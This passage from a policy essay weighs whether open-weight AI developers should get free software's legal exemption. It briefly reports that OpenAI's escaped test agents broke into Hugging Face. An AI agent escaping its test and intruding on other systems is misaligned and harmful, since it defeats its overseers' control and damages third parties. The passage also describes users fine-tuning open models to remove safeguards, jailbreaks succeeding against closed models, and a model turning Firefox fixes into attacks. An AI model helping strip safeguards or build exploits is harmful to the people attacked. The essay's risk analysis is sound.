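2. Anyone can inspect and repair it.
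3. A business that builds it into a product is responsible for the product's safety.
4. Legal duties would deter people from sharing useful work.
5. Open-weight models resemble free software in all these ways.
6. The law should therefore spare their developers too.

The argument fails if the exemption depends on one of these features and open-weight models lack it. It also fails if the models have another feature, such as an ability to help with serious crimes, that outweighs their resemblance to free software.

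### What developers earn from open weights

Z.ai, a Beijing company founded by researchers from Tsinghua University, is a useful test of the claim about earnings. Its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. Z.ai's revenue had doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025. The company was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July.

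Z.ai gives its weights away and sells access to the same models. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, the model was at first available only through the company's own services, including a coding plan, and the weights were due two weeks later. Free weights probably also attract customers to those services.

Epoch AI's comparison with the closed frontier also includes open-weight models from the companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI and Google.

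Even so, a company that publishes its weights gives up some income. Hosting firms such as Together AI and Fireworks can offer the same model, as the Manhattan Institute notes, and under a permissive licence they don't have to pay the developer. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), in the newsletter Interconnects, predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of the year.

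This matters for the theory that businesses should pay for injuries because they can spread the cost over their customers. Z.ai can add the expected cost of accidents to the price of its own service, but it can't charge for copies that other people run. It is therefore somewhat less able to spread the cost than a company selling a closed model, but much more able than a volunteer who publishes a sensor library.

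The claim that developers earn nothing is true of many university groups and of hobbyists who fine-tune models. But it supports an exemption for non-commercial developers, which the EU's product laws already provide, rather than one for open-weight models in general.

### What outsiders can learn from weights

CAISI could evaluate GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission or help because the model's weights were available to download. The centre got them from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, and ran the model on its own servers.

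Some safety research is impossible without access to a model's weights. The release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, says some of its research depends on open weights.

Open weights also make results easier to check. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) observes that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on them. Researchers can repeat an experiment on the same open-weight model as long as someone keeps a copy of the file.

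But inspecting weights is different from reading source code. A programmer reading Log4j's code could find the instruction behind the 2021 flaw and see why it was dangerous. Nobody can read the 753 billion numbers that make up GLM-5.3 that way. Outsiders mostly learn about a model by testing it, which can reveal dangerous abilities but can rarely prove that the model has none.

Weights also don't include the training data. Kapoor and colleagues explain that researchers need the data to work out whether it caused a model's biases, or whether the model scored well on a test only because the data contained the questions. A model is much closer to free software when its developer also publishes the data and training code.

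### Repairing and recalling a model

When programmers find a bug in a free library, they can rewrite a few lines and publish a new version. A model has no faulty line to rewrite, so its developer normally corrects bad behaviour through more training, which can also affect other behaviour, and then has to publish new weights. Outsiders can also train the model further, for example to adapt it to a language its developer neglected.

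The correction then has to reach the users. A company that runs a closed model can fix it for everybody at once, but an open-weight fix works only if the people who built on the model choose to adopt it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, a leading open-weight developer, so it includes a developer's view. Z.ai's page for its newest model, *GLM-5.3*, showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, along with three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. Each of those versions would need its own correction.

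Users of ordinary software are also slow to update, but they usually have more reason to install a fix than people who misuse an open-weight model. A company that uses a vulnerable library is usually the one in danger, so it benefits from the fix. If a model helps people break into hospital computer systems, a criminal has every reason to keep the old version, and the hospital cannot update the criminal's copy.

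Users can also remove the safeguards that a developer trained into a model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable these safeguards. Tse and colleagues warn that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data.

Neither open-weight models nor free software can be recalled once published. Attackers have long had access to Metasploit, a free tool for testing network security, but most people would not want a law that made its developers responsible for every break-in that used it. So the fact that models can't be recalled doesn't by itself justify treating them more strictly than software, though it matters more as models become able to do more harm.

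Open-weight models may even make free software harder to repair. The code for a Firefox security fix can become public before users get the update, which gives attackers a brief chance to work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A capable closed model could probably do the same, but its developer would have some chance of noticing.

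### When nobody builds a product

If a volunteer's open-source sensor library causes an electric blanket to burn someone, the blanket company is responsible, so EU law can exempt the volunteer. The same reasoning applies to the developer of an open-weight model that a toy company builds into a talking doll.

This argument works less well when a hosting firm lets customers send requests directly to the model. The firm has not designed a product for a particular use, but it knows which models it runs and can refuse customers. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with such firms. A general cloud company that only rents out servers may not know that its customer is running a model.

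When someone runs a model privately, no business stands between the developer and the user. Suppose a man downloads a model and uses it to break into a clinic's patient records. He has committed a crime, but the police may never find him, and he may have no money to compensate the patients. The patients also never agreed to the risk, unlike the people who used the home-built insulin apps, who accepted it for themselves or their children.

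For now, the size of the best open-weight models limits private use. GLM-5.3's weights take up about 750 gigabytes even at one byte per number, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. Tse and colleagues therefore think that the risk of misuse of frontier open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But this protection doesn't last long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year or less.

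Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that there were no settled norms for dividing responsibility between the developer and the user of an open model. They recommended that developers state which safety measures they had taken and which they were leaving to others. Such statements would help a toy company choose a model, but they would not stop someone from using the model to attack a clinic.

### Whether duties would deter useful sharing

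The benefits of sharing are real, though hard to measure. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's escaped test agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face investigated with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading US models had blocked its requests for help. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system that much of the internet runs on. It also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

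Open-weight models can be much cheaper to run than closed ones. In one of AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low prices help attackers as much as they help small firms that want to test their own defences.

There is less evidence about the wider economic benefit. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes worldwide in the long run, but acknowledges that few studies cover open-weight models. An estimate for software is weak evidence of the economic benefit of models.

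Legal duties might well lead a volunteer with no income to stop publishing rather than hire a lawyer, as open-source groups warned when the EU was drafting its Cyber Resilience Act. A large developer has more to gain from a release and can absorb more cost. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, gave selected security partners early access, and still published the model. This suggests that a short period of testing needn't stop a release, though a voluntary two-week delay is little evidence of how the company would react to heavy liability.

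An exemption from safety duties would not remove every reason developers have for withholding their models' weights. The Manhattan Institute says that leading US laboratories don't release even their older models, partly because they fear that competitors will copy them through distillation.

### Marginal risk as a test

Much of the disagreement about open weights is over what to compare them with. A model that explains how a disease spreads adds little danger if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues called the extra danger from an open model, beyond that from closed models or existing technology, its "marginal risk". They proposed six steps for assessing it:

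1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the danger, but this didn't mean they were wrong.

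They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image generators had already caused documented harm, and people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and, in many cases, run them on a phone.

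The clearest harm that Kapoor and colleagues identified came from models small enough to run on a phone. Training a model that small is very unlikely to take 10^25 operations, so a compute threshold set at that level would miss it. A ban on the harmful use, like the one the EU adopted in 2026, fits this case better.

The US telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), also considered the marginal risk of open-weight models in a report ordered by President Biden. It recommended that the government monitor the models' risks but not restrict the models then available. It advised officials to collect and evaluate evidence, act if necessary, and keep the option of restricting certain kinds of weights later. NTIA acknowledged that its report offered relatively little insight into future models.

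Some of the evidence behind the low estimate for security flaws is now out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. They also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The Firefox attacks were carried out for research rather than crime, but they put that assumption in doubt.

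The method has another weakness if it always compares a new model with the latest open one. Suppose that every two months a developer publishes a model slightly better at hacking than the last. Each release adds little risk, but the total after two years could be large. A regulator can avoid this by using a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any AI model. Kapoor and colleagues also caution that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has imagined yet.

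### How far open models trail closed ones

Recent estimates put open-weight models months behind the frontier, which gives defenders much less time to prepare for each new ability than a gap of several years would. The estimates in the table use different tests, and some measure general ability while others measure only hacking, so they don't show a single trend. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reports CAISI's figure for DeepSeek, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the British estimate.

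| Who measured it, and when | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, for GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, for GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
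| Epoch AI, October 2026, for GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 separate hacking tasks. It also ran longer tests on simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute then looked for closed models that performed about as well and compared release dates. In its earlier tests of open-weight models from 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

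These gaps may make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. Interconnects argues that closed models have strengths that benchmarks capture badly and tend to be more useful than open ones with similar scores. The July 2026 results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 also show a wide gap between the best open and closed models. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. But on a set of 41 harder tasks, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

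AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. After that, attackers may have abilities like those of today's closed models without the same safeguards. A six-month gap therefore gives a hospital about six months to fix the flaws that the newest closed models can find, which is a short time if it updates its software once a year.

### Closed models are misused too

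Supporters of open weights reply that keeping a model closed doesn't prevent misuse. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. Even a company that watches its users closely may struggle to tell a criminal looking for security flaws from an employee paid to find them.

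The reply shows that a fair comparison must account for closed models' imperfect safeguards, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of release are equally risky. An attacker using a closed model has to get past its safeguards repeatedly, and the developer may block the account or close the loophole. With an open-weight model, one person can remove the safeguards once and share the result with everyone.

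Recent open-weight models have also had weak safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests but never refused to help develop working attacks when the request had no obviously criminal purpose. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block such work either. Developers could strengthen these safeguards, but CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around even good ones.

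There is less evidence that open-weight models have caused harm than that they could. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of these models. A year later, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. But an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the attack is weak evidence about open-weight models in particular.

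It is also unclear whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different victims, since a technology company with its own security team can make good use of a free model but a village clinic probably can't.

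### Three ways to write an exemption

The table compares what three designs would require of open-weight developers. Its danger line is a level of ability measured by testing, and its steward duties are modelled on those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

| Developer and model | Full exemption | Exemption up to a danger line | Steward duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, modest model | None | None | Safety policy and cooperation |
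| Company, modest model | None | None | Safety policy and incident reports |
| Company, model that can write working attacks | None | Testing and safeguards before release | Safety policy and incident reports |

#### Full exemption

A full exemption is simple enough that volunteers don't have to wonder whether it applies. It makes sense for weak models, which can do little harm, so the burden of any duty would outweigh its benefit. For the most capable models, its weakness is that it removes the check before publication, as the White House's reported exemption does.

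#### An exemption up to a danger line

The EU AI Act already ends its open-source exemption for models with systemic risk, although it initially identifies them by training compute. Özcan and colleagues would let developers release a capable model openly only with credible evidence that its risks were manageable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports drawing a line somewhere, since it warns that certain models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards.

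GLM-5.3 shows why the line should depend on tests of ability. Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, but later training alone more than doubled its predecessor's scores on benchmarks for exploiting security flaws. The company had trained it on hacking tasks, but wrote that this ability "developed faster than we expected". A regulator that looked mainly at the first and largest stage of training would have seen no difference between the two models. Tests before release revealed the change in time for Z.ai to delay publishing the weights.

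Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open-weight models, because a closed developer can reduce some of the risk through monitoring and restricted access. A company might then be allowed to sell access to a model but not yet to publish its weights. The threshold could rise as defences improve, so a refusal to allow publication need not be permanent.

It matters who tests a model because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. An article in Just Security proposes common US standards for open and closed models, covering, for example, hidden backdoors and how easily attackers can take control of an agent. These standards would make models easier to compare, but testers would also have to measure what an open-weight model can do without safeguards.

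#### Duties modelled on open-source stewards

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, stewards of free software have light duties and cannot be fined. A similar role for AI models could require an organisation to publish its test results, say which versions it still maintains, give people a way to report dangerous behaviour, and warn hosting firms when it learns of a serious problem. Some of this is close to what TC260, a Chinese standards body, recommends. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security.

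These duties would help with accidents. If a fine-tuned medical chatbot turned out to give the wrong dose, a steward could warn hosts and other developers, most of whom would want to know. The duties would do little against deliberate misuse, because a criminal can ignore the warning.

The Cyber Resilience Act can be lenient with stewards because a manufacturer usually has the full duties for the finished product. Nobody has those duties when a person runs a model directly. The steward role also suits a non-profit that maintains a model for others better than it suits a company like Z.ai, which earns money from its model and can afford to do more than maintain a cybersecurity policy and a contact address.

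A legislature could combine the two designs by giving steward duties to organisations whose models fall below the danger threshold and requiring testing for models above it. Individuals who fine-tune weak models would have no duties, as under the Cyber Resilience Act. This would address the concern about deterring volunteers without exempting the models that could do the most harm.

People could still download an untested model from a country without such rules. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the risks of open weights an area of mutual interest between countries. Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3 suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer sees some value in testing before release.
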